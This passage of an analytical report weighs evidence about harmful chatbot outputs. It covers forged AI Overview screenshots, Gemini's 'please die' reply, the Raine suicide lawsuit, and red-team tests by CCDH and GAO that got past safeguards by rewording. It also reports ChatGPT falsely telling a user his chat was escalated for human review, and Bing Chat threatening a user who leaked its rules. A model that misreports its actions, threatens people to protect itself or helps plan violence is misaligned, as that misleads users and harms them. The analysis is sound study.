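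| Answer in the screenshot | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Put glue in pizza sauce | Real | Google acknowledged it |
| Eat rocks for their minerals | Real | Google acknowledged it, and a reporter received a similar answer |
| Jump off a bridge as a remedy for depression | Forged | Google denied it |
| Unsafe advice about smoking while pregnant and about leaving dogs in cars | Forged | Google denied it |
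| Clean a washing machine with two products that give off toxic gas when mixed | Not settled | People shared it; Reid's post does not mention it |

The real answers can be traced to their sources, which provides useful evidence that does not depend on Google's word. According to The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024), the glue advice seemed to come from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Reid added that a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and that hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The forged answer about depression also cited a Reddit user, so a citation in a screenshot is not proof until somebody looks up the source.

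The New York Times at first treated the forged answer about depression as a real Google result. On 24 May it published a correction, based on a Google spokeswoman's statement that the result was fake and had never appeared. The corrected article describes the screenshot as manipulated.

Other outlets were less careful. Quartz listed the same answer as a real viral case, then a few lines later quoted Reid's statement that the dangerous results about depression had never appeared. The article carries no correction. Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews* included the advice on smoking in pregnancy among the feature's mistakes, although Reid had named that topic among the forgeries. The depression forgery was apparently still circulating almost four months later. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves a September note in which an X user called a post's image doctored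 and linked to a fact-check of the depression story.

Google's sorting of real answers from fake ones is open to doubt, because the company had an obvious interest in disowning the worst answers. Reid encouraged people who came across the screenshots to run the searches themselves, but by then this was a poor test. She wrote in the same post that Google had made more than a dozen technical changes and removed some answers. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, reports that Fortune's journalists tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no AI Overview, so the glue answer would have looked fake by Reid's test although it was certainly real.

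Google had further confused the issue earlier, when the spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company had seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Those are very different, but a hurried reader could easily assume both kinds were fake.

Google's denials are still probably true. The company acknowledged the glue and rock answers even though they were humiliating, and it could search its records for the others. A false denial would also have been risky, because a user with the original result could have exposed it. But outsiders cannot confirm that an answer never appeared, because only Google can see the logs.

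The forgeries matter for risk assessment because they were more alarming than most of the real answers. Someone who cites the affair as proof that Google's AI encouraged suicide is relying on a fake. The genuine answers support a narrower conclusion, that the system could not reliably tell satire and jokes from advice. That failure could still be dangerous. The washing-machine answer may be an example, but the evidence for that answer is weaker. Reporters also found other errors themselves. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* describes an AI Overview that claimed dogs had played in the National Football League.

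### Gemini's "please die" reply

The evidence for Gemini's threat to a student in November 2024 is much stronger. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it produced a short message that called him a burden on society and ended "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* includes a screenshot and interviews with Reddy and his sister Sumedha, who was beside him at the time.

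A share link to the conversation also circulated, so readers could find the reply on Google's own site, below a series of homework questions. Google then confirmed the reply to CBS, saying that it was an example of the "non-sensical" responses language models sometimes give, that it had violated the company's policies, and that the company had taken action to prevent similar replies. Google had publicly disowned forged screenshots of AI Overviews six months earlier, so it had good reason to disown this reply too if it could.

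Together these establish that the reply was authentic about as firmly as is possible in a public case without the logs. It is slightly less certain that the reply was obtained fairly. Some users on Reddit and other forums suggested that the student had manipulated the chatbot or altered its output. Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke the reply, and Google did not answer CBS's specific questions about whether manipulation could produce one like it. A share link cannot completely rule out hidden instructions, but nobody seems to have produced evidence of any, and Google treated the reply in its statement as a fault in its own system. The reply was most likely genuine and unprovoked.

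An earlier version of the CBS report does not include the student's full name or the suggestion of manipulation, so anyone who cites that version misses the only real dispute about the case. Google's confirmation that Gemini produced the reply is also separate from its description of the reply as nonsensical. The company could establish from its records that Gemini produced the words, but it published nothing to explain why.

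### Raine v. OpenAI: real quotations, disputed selection

In some cases there is hardly any doubt that the output is authentic, and the dispute is almost entirely about whether it is presented fairly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help. They quote damaging exchanges in their complaint.

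The family also counted mentions of suicide. According to Fortune (2025), Adam made 213 and ChatGPT made 1,275, while OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), said in testimony to the US Senate that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide six times as often as his son.

OpenAI argued in court on 25 November 2025 that a "full reading" of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI said the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context.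 It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement carried by Claims Journal, he said OpenAI was trying to "find fault in everyone else", including Adam, whom the company accused of breaking its terms of use. He was responding about blame and did not really answer the charge of selective quotation. OpenAI itself reported, in an update of 17 December, that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. That choice is a better answer to the charge, because people who had badly misrepresented a conversation would have good reason to keep the rest hidden.

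The two descriptions of the chats are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line on many occasions and give dangerous help on others. According to Fortune's summary, the family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. One possible explanation is that Adam's conversations went on for months. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had said in August that ChatGPT is trained to direct people to hotlines, but that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations.

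Neither side's total is strong evidence of how ChatGPT behaved when it mattered most. The word "suicide" can appear in a harmful reply, a sincere warning or the full name of the American crisis line, so some of OpenAI's 100 referrals probably count toward the family's 1,275 mentions. A referral could end a dangerous exchange, or it could be one line in a reply that then gives the dangerous information anyway. A hundred good replies are evidence of how the system usually behaved, but they do not offset a harmful one.

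The number of suicide warnings a chatbot gave depends on what qualifies as a warning. For The Washington Post's *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging* (2025), journalists analysed Adam's account data and counted 74 warnings against suicide, while OpenAI's figure was more than 100. These figures could both be correct, because OpenAI's includes advice to contact trusted people as well as crisis services, and the newspaper may have counted something narrower or looked at a different period. The newspaper's analysis was independent, but its data came from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

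A fair assessment would put the messages in order and look at each point where Adam disclosed a plan or an attempt, what ChatGPT replied, and whether the replies got worse as the conversations got longer. It would also need to cover their ordinary conversations. A New York Times article preserved in the AI Incident Database describes conversations about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama. These help to show how Adam came to rely on the chatbot, though they do not excuse a harmful reply.

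The case has not yet produced that assessment. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the court order that coordinated the lawsuits against OpenAI, lists Raine among them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that coordination is meant to let one court handle the steps before trial, since the suits raise common questions. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

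The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December and that the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects what the families must prove. No trial or ruling on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death has been reported, so the quotations in the complaint remain one side's selection.

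Word counts also appear in a newer suit in the group. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas without being asked. The count cannot show this, because both words are common in discussions of Stoic philosophy, which Mathias had been reading about. The order of the messages could show whether Mathias or the chatbot raised those ideas first.

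### Reading a whole transcript

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Allan Brooks's complete ChatGPT transcripts with Brooks's permission. The public lacks this kind of access in Raine. The transcripts run to more than a million words. For nearly a month in 2025, the chatbot had encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

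One of Adler's findings shows that an authentic output can still contain false claims, so its content needs checking too. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the matter internally. When he asked about progress a few hours later, it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review" as a "high-severity incident". These claims were false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email.

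A chatbot's account of what its maker is doing is only generated text, even though a genuine screenshot of that reply would have looked like proof that OpenAI knew about the danger and had classed it as serious. Reporters need separate evidence, such as the company's own messages. Adler also had OpenAI's messages to Brooks, who had contacted its support team directly. After an automated screening message, Brooks received advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. When he objected, he got a generic message about the chatbot's errors.

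The full transcripts also let Adler look for patterns that a few quotations could not establish. He found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the problem was not limited to one or two bad replies. This suggests that the company had the means to detect the problem automatically, though it does not mean that anyone at OpenAI saw those flags during the conversations.

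Adler's readers see only the passages he chose, and they have to trust his selection because very few people will ever read the other million words. The transcripts came from Brooks, and a user could edit such a file, although inventing a month of consistent conversation would be extremely difficult. A transcript may also omit the system prompt or some of what the software had stored about the user. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and his case is in the same coordinated group as Raine. The litigation may let both sides compare his copy with the company's records.

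## How much of the output came from the prompt?

Even with a genuine and complete transcript, a reader has to judge how much the user contributed to the output. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph telling somebody to die. It could come after a homework question, after weeks of messages about despair, after a request for a villain's speech in a play, or on a user's fortieth attempt to get past the safeguards. The same paragraph would indicate a different risk in each case.

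The prompt always has some influence on the reply. What matters is how much it raised the chance of a harmful one. If a plain version of the request gets a harmful reply with probability p_0, and the user's actual wording gets one with probability p_1, the share of harmful replies that depended on the wording is

(p_1 − p_0) / p_1

If the plain request produces a harmful reply 2% of the time and the reworded one 40%, the rewording accounts for 95% of the harmful replies to the reworded request. The company may still be at fault, because better safeguards might have kept both figures near zero. To measure the product's contribution, testers have to keep the prompt the same and change the system.

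### A scale of user effort

The steps below run from no effort to a great deal.

| Step | What the user does | Example | Risk it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks an ordinary question | The student whom Gemini told to die | Accident |
| 2 | Talks at length in distress or delusion, without seeking harm | Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT | Vulnerable users |
| 3 | Openly asks for something harmful | A teenager asks how to hide an eating disorder | Vulnerable users, impulsive misuse |
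| 4 | Adds a fictional frame or a simple excuse | A user asks for the same advice as part of a story | Vulnerable users, casual misuse |
| 5 | Works to defeat the safeguards, rewording after each refusal | Mindgard's researchers | Deliberate misuse |

In a long emotional conversation, much of the text that steers the model may come from a user who doesn't want the result. Brooks's messages helped produce ChatGPT's false claims, but he was not trying to get them. A company can truthfully say that such messages made the reply more likely, but that is a weak excuse when it offers the product to the general public, some of whom will be ill or in crisis. People in crisis are no less vulnerable if they break the company's rules, as OpenAI accused Adam Raine of doing.

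When a prompt asks for fiction, a death threat in the output can be just a line of dialogue, but instructions for making a weapon are just as usable when a character recites them. The test is whether the content stays dangerous outside the story. A realistic picture of a murdered politician stays dangerous because anyone can post it without the prompt.

Finding a prompt that works may take a weekend, but once it is online, others can copy it in seconds. Mindgard itself started from a prompt that people were already sharing. A method that began at step 5 can therefore become usable by people who would otherwise have given up at the first refusal, at least until the company blocks it.

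### Bing Image Creator, 2023

In late 2023, Microsoft and the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler disagreed about how much a user's effort to get a harmful output should excuse the product, as Fowler described in *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023).

In early October, just after Microsoft added OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to Image Creator, Bing's picture generator, a 30-year-old Canadian artist named Josh McDuffie asked the tool for pictures of mass shootings and beheadings. He belonged to an online community whose AI pictures are sometimes in very bad taste. After some experimenting, he found a prompt that worked, which he called the "kill prompt". It was in ordinary English, worded so that the filters did not catch what it described.

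McDuffie then tried versions of the prompt that named particular groups and people. Image Creator produced images of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Pope Francis with their necks cut open, and of Sikh and Navajo people with gruesome injuries. He then decided his experiments had gone too far and reported the prompt to Microsoft.

Three days earlier, Microsoft had launched a programme that paid up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI features. It rejected his report after two days because the problem did not meet its requirements for a security vulnerability. He reworded the report, and Microsoft rejected it again. Fowler submitted the prompt himself and got the same rejection email. He also filled in Bing's form for reporting problematic pictures, waited a week and heard nothing.

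Microsoft responded only after Fowler approached it as a journalist. A spokesman, Donny Turnbaugh, said that some people were trying to use the technology "in ways that were not intended". On 27 November the company conceded that "there is more we could have done". On 5 December it said that the prompt had used "very specific language to bypass our system" and that it had improved its defences. By then McDuffie's exact prompt no longer worked, but after he changed a few words, Image Creator still produced people with injured necks and faces, though with less blood. Fowler's column includes a picture of Biden that Fowler made on 26 December.

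Microsoft's point about the user was reasonable, because McDuffie wanted gore, experimented until he got it, and broke Microsoft's rules by doing so. His pictures are not evidence that someone making an innocent request, such as a birthday card design, would get a violent image. The violent images that Microsoft's Copilot Designer later produced are such evidence, because they came from plain prompts. The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads* compares Microsoft's argument to the usual defence of Photoshop, that nobody blames its maker for the fakes people create with it. The Decoder replies that AI makes such pictures far easier to produce.

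Microsoft's website said that Image Creator had controls to prevent harmful images, a promise Adobe never made about Photoshop. Refusing harmful requests was therefore part of what the product was supposed to do, and the main reason to have such controls is that some people try to make harmful images.

Microsoft also knew that people were trying to make harmful images with Image Creator. In October, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* described how 4chan users were using it to make antisemitic propaganda and how far-right forums were sharing advice on avoiding its moderation. Microsoft sent Bellingcat almost the same sentence about unintended uses that it later sent to Fowler.

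Fowler also tried the prompt on about half a dozen competing products, and all but one refused. OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 also blocked it. Microsoft was using the same model, so the difference was probably in the safeguards around it. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Bellingcat that Microsoft "implements their own safety mitigations" for DALL-E 3.

This comparison is less fair than it looks because McDuffie had developed the prompt against Microsoft's product. Someone who spent as long on a rival might well have found different wording that worked on it. Bellingcat's experiments suggest that the rivals were not always stricter. When Bellingcat gave three of them a prompt for a cartoon bear as a Nazi commander, none refused, although Image Creator generally produced more explicit Nazi symbols.

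The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 621*. Its automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause and "unintentional" as the intent. Microsoft did not intend the pictures, but McDuffie got exactly what he asked for. A researcher who sorted the database by intent would count the case as an accident.

The case is good evidence that in late 2023 a persistent amateur could get past Image Creator's safeguards, and that others could then reuse the wording. The three rejected reports, two from McDuffie and one from Fowler, are evidence of a separate failure in how Microsoft handled warnings, regardless of McDuffie's motives.

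### Tests with a fixed set of requests

McDuffie kept trying until something worked, and nobody published a count of his failed attempts. Testers can avoid this problem by writing their requests in advance and scoring every reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, has done this several times.

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. They held screen-recorded conversations of up to two hours about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, guided by 20 prepared prompts for each child. They then repeated the requests to collect 1,200 responses. Education Week (2025) reports that 638 of these (53%) were harmful. If the researchers used all 60 prompts equally often, they ran each one 20 times, which is enough to average out most of the random variation between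 replies.

The scoring rule matters because many replies were mixed. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then provided detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. Counting such a reply as harmful seems right, since a child can ignore the warning and follow the plan. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. KIRO 7's *Tech Talk* reports that a local American newsroom ran its own tests and confirmed some of the group's claims.

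CCDH later asked GPT-5, which OpenAI had described as safer, the same questions. The share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website. The original study had reported 53%, not 43%, so the two studies must have differed in their models, samples or scoring. The increase is therefore meaningful only within the second study, and comparing the two 53% figures would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

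*Safety Not Found*, a study that appeared in November 2026, gives the most useful result for judging the user's contribution. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), testers posing as children got harmful responses 41% of the time, and 82% of the time when they used simple techniques to get around refusals. The article credits the study to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", which appears to be the group behind the Fake Friend research, since the article credits it with that work too.

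By the formula above, the tricks account for half of the harmful responses in the second condition. If every request that succeeded without a trick would also have succeeded with one, the tricks turned about 69% of the safe responses into harmful ones (41 of the remaining 59 percentage points). The 41% rate matters more for children's safety because those requests needed no tricks. The 82% rate suggests that many refusals would fail if a teenager tried a second time.

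### Tests about violent attacks

*Killer Apps*, a March 2026 study by CCDH and the broadcaster CNN, tested each of ten chatbots on 18 scenarios involving violence, including school shootings, bombings of places of worship and assassinations. Testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. According to Android Authority, they played distressed users who moved gradually toward violence.

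The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) describes the assistance as advice on places to target and weapons to use. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, across all the chatbots, about 75% of responses gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

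These testers stated their intent openly. The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes a user who told a Meta chatbot that women were "manipulative and stupid", asked how to punish them, then asked for a map of a particular high school and a nearby place to buy a gun. The chatbot offered "some top options to consider". A parent might ask for the same map, or a hunter about the same gun, but the earlier messages gave the system plain grounds to refuse, which makes the output look worse. Meta said that it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

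Gizmodo thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour, which seems fair. CCDH campaigns for stricter rules, and it chose both the scenarios and the scoring. The 75% figure covers only replies in those conversations, so it doesn't measure how likely a violent teenager is to get help from a chatbot. The differences between chatbots are harder to dismiss, because all ten faced the same scenarios. Loaded questions alone cannot explain why one product helped every time while another usually tried to talk the user out of violence.

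The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested safeguards that should work when users try no tricks. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, none of the promised parental alerts arrived.

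Long conversations are slower to test and harder to standardise than single requests. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes one attempt to test them by the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. The foundation tested how 11 chatbots respond to a person who arrives with a grievance and might be drawn toward violence.

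### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, provides an extreme example of prompting for harmful output. In spring 2026, its investigators deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards of four chatbots at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO released the results that November.

In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators chose the four most widely used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform then produced an attack plan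 in less than 12 hours.

GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. One of the experts was the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Viability is a stricter standard than CCDH's, since a reply could sound alarming and still be useless to an attacker. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the companies.

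GAO tested each platform only once and succeeded on all four. If the platforms all had the same true success rate, a rate as low as 47% would still produce four successes about one time in 20 (0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05). For any single platform, one success is even weaker evidence about the rate. Even a low rate would not be very reassuring, because an attacker who fails can try again. The 12 hours is also a loose measure of effort, since a person could send ten prompts in that time or several hundred.

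*GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of 11 news outlets, found that some outlets covering the investigators' results stressed that the safeguards had failed, while others stressed that the investigators had circumvented them. Kevin Walsh of GAO said that the safeguards "failed". Both descriptions are accurate, because the safeguards detected the danger but did not prevent the outcome. They would have stopped a casual user who gave up at the first refusal, so the test is evidence about determined attackers but hardly any about accidents.

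The companies told GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. They also objected, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, a type it considers lower-risk and moderates differently. That could limit how far the Grok result applies to free accounts, although an attacker can also buy a subscription.

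### Do testers ask what real users would ask?

Critics of such tests often object that no real user behaves like the testers. A real 13-year-old probably wouldn't work through 20 prepared questions about one subject in a sitting, and hardly anyone spends half a day coaxing a chatbot into planning a bombing. The objection is close to decisive against anyone who cites these tests to show what happens in ordinary use.

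The objection that the output came from the prompt is much weaker against claims about people who want something harmful. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. According to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Real users clearly bring violent plans to these products, although neither report establishes that a chatbot gave useful help.

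The usual reply to the objection is that real attackers are persistent too. Bellingcat's report supports this for propaganda. Bellingcat found 254 posts on one 4chan board that linked to Image Creator after 1 October 2023, some of which shared ways around the filters. These people were doing much the same thing as McDuffie, with worse intentions. Bombers are rarer, and there is less evidence that they are as persistent. ABC News does not describe the gunmen getting around any safeguards, and they may not have needed to.

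Persistence is also riskier for an attacker than for a tester. GAO's investigators had nothing to fear from a suspended account or a call to the police. One platform locked their account only after supplying the information. That was too late to keep the plan from them, but it might have been early enough to catch a real attacker if the company had also alerted the police. A test that measures only whether the plan appears does not account for that possibility.

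The missing control group matters most for claims about added danger. Bot Mutiny notes that GAO acknowledged the information was not new. GAO argued that the platforms had assembled it in hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months. That is plausible, and if true it would give an attacker a serious advantage. To measure that advantage, GAO would have had to give the same task to a second team with a search engine and no chatbot.

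## What does a violent or threatening output reveal about the model?

Even when the prompt explains most of a harmful output, the model contributed too, because another model might have answered the same prompt harmlessly. People who cite a threat as evidence about AI risk are usually making a claim about that contribution. Some claim that careless training or another specific cause produced the threat, while others claim that it reveals a lasting trait, such as hostility toward anyone who gets in the system's way.

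A single violent or threatening output can't establish that a model has a lasting violent character, because it shows only what the model could produce after one particular text, including the system prompt and any web pages the software added. A lasting character would show up after many different texts, including ones that gave no cue for it. The model's developer can often find out more, but it may publish only a brief description, as Google did when it called Gemini's "please die" reply nonsensical.

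### Bing Chat's threats of February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot that ran on a new OpenAI model. People on the waiting list soon began to post strange conversations, and Willison (2023) collected several of them in *Bing*.

One user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film had not come out yet because the year was 2022. When the user corrected it, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, then accused the user of wasting its time. "You have not been a good user," it wrote, and offered a button for admitting the mistake. The date error was not unusual, since Fortune (2023) lists trouble with basic questions about the current year among the faults users were reporting.

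The best-known threat went to Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had recently published what appeared to be Bing's system prompt. He asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, and which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. Bing searched the web for his name and found his posts about the leak. It then called him a potential threat and wrote "My rules are more important than not harming you". It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

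Willison was fairly sure the conversations were genuine, because they resembled what other users, including a technology writer he trusted, were getting. Microsoft did not discuss individual replies in *The new Bing & Edge*, its blog post about the first week of testing, but it accepted that users could provoke Bing into responses outside its "designed tone".

### Misaligned aims, role-play or instructions?

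The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger listed von Hagen's exchange, the Avatar argument and other examples in a post that month titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023). "Misaligned" can mean that a system behaves in ways its developers do not want, as Bing plainly did. It can also mean that the system has aims of its own, such as protecting itself, and makes threats to achieve them.

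Hubinger did not go as far as claiming hidden aims in his post, though it is often useful to people who argue for them. He mainly concluded that Microsoft and OpenAI had done a surprisingly poor job of fine-tuning, the further training meant to make a model behave well. He did not know why Bing was worse than ChatGPT. He raised a "scary hypothesis" that Bing ran on a larger model and that failures resembling goal-directed behaviour are harder to remove from more capable models. This hypothesis matters a great deal because, if it were true, the problem would tend to grow as models improved. But his examples, striking screenshots from one product, could not test it.

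*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) instead explains such outputs as role-play. The system prompt describes a character, usually a friendly assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that character might. But the description is short, and every new message adds to it or overrides part of it, so a user can change the character without meaning to. The training data contains many stories about rejected lovers and AI systems that attack people to protect themselves. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, the model becomes more likely to produce similar lines.

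They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that a chatbot that threatens a user has likewise not committed to being a hostile character, and that regenerating the threatening reply might produce an apology.

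Microsoft blamed chats of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model about what it was answering. It added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Two days later, in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced a limit of five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. Willison instead suspected the model's instructions. The leaked system prompt made him think that Microsoft had relied on written rules, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings. One of the rules in the prompt told Bing to be "interesting, entertaining and engaging".

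### What the transcripts support

Von Hagen's exchange does not fit Microsoft's explanation well. Bing's reply opened with "Hello, this is Bing", and according to the leaked rules it was supposed to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation. So the threat probably came in its first reply, well before the fifteenth question, where a limit of five exchanges would not have prevented it.

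Bing's instructions explain much more of what it wrote. In the leaked text, the rules are "confidential and permanent", the same words Bing used to von Hagen. Bing's list of what it would do with a harmful request (add a disclaimer, summarise search results harmlessly, or do a similar but harmless task) follows the leaked safety rules almost item by item. The rule against writing creative content for politicians and activists even appears in the middle of the threat, where it makes no sense. Willison thought the leaked text was probably close to the real one because several people had extracted nearly the same document in different ways.

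However, the leaked rules contained no instruction to threaten anyone. Von Hagen asked Bing to choose between its rules and his safety, and its searches then turned up the fact that he had exposed those rules. From there, it was easy to continue with a story in which a machine confronts the person who hacked it, and the model must have learned from its training data how such stories go. The instructions, the question, the search results and the training all seem to have contributed.

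The Avatar conversation fits Microsoft's account better. Willison quotes or describes 12 messages from the user, and Bing accuses the user of wasting time in reply to the eighth. The new limit would probably have ended the chat while Bing was still being polite. But the user was patient throughout, so Bing was not reflecting a hostile tone. More likely, Bing's own replies escalated the argument. Its repeated claims that the user was wrong became part of the text it was continuing, and an increasingly exasperated character fitted that text well.

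Both transcripts can be explained without assuming that the model had a lasting aim. A fault in the model could still have contributed, since, according to Willison, ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything comparable. The comparison supports Hubinger's complaint about fine-tuning, although ChatGPT also had different instructions and did not search the web for its users' names.

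### Observations that would separate the readings

Someone with access to the system could test each explanation by changing one part of the context at a time and generating many replies to each version.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting aims | Threats continue after testers delete the rules, reword the question and use unrelated subjects | Small changes to the context make the threats disappear |
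| Role-play | The character changes with the story, and replies regenerated from one point vary | The same hostility appears in contexts that suggest very different characters |
| Instructions or long chats | Deleting certain lines or shortening the chat sharply reduces threats | Threats are just as common in short chats without those lines |

Suppose von Hagen's question produced a threat 30% of the time with the leaked rules in place and 3% of the time without them. The rules would account for 90% of the threats made in response to that question. The case for a lasting disposition would be much stronger if the rate stayed near 30% without the rules, and also when a stranger with no connection to the leak asked a neutral version of the question. It would be stronger still if a model with access to email acted on the threat, even when doing so made its assigned task harder.

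Regenerating the reply is the easiest of these tests, but people can misread the result. Shanahan and colleagues propose it for false statements, because a model that is making something up will give very different answers each time, while one trained on wrong information will keep giving roughly the same answer. They warn that a model playing a deliberate liar may also be consistent, though testers can expose it by asking the same question in different contexts. Consistent threats in one context also prove little, because a strongly worded prompt can force nearly the same reply every time.

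Role-play and instructions are compatible explanations, because role-play describes how any context affects the output, and instructions are part of the context. The disagreement is over whether the hostility persists when the context changes.

A weakness of the role-play account is that its defenders could describe almost any result as a role. If a model threatened people in every context, they could say it was consistently playing a hostile character. Distinguishing the model from its character would then make little practical difference, since companies deliberately train their products to keep one character across millions of conversations, and a fault in that character would be a fault in the product. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet had such training. They say that its effect on their account is unclear and that the line between the model and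 its characters may start to break down. They also cite experiments in which some kinds of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a wish for self-preservation.

A threat can be harmful even if it is role-play. If a chatbot that can send email or move money steals from someone while playing a thief, the victim loses just as much as in any other theft. Shanahan and colleagues make this point themselves, and it is the best reason not to use their role-play account to dismiss such threats.

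Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were cautious about drawing conclusions from Bing. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky answered "yes and no" to whether Bing's behavior was the first sign of the risks he had written about, and his best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a familiar kind of story. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* concluded that Bing was not an example of the most worrying kind of misalignment, but that it revealed a little about how carefully large companies release AI systems. This seems about right, because there is far better evidence that Microsoft released a product with serious faults than that the product wanted anything.

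### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Microsoft explained Bing's behaviour only in general terms. xAI, as Grok's maker was then called, gave a much more specific explanation after the chatbot praised Hitler on X, which makes it easier to examine what a company's own account can add.

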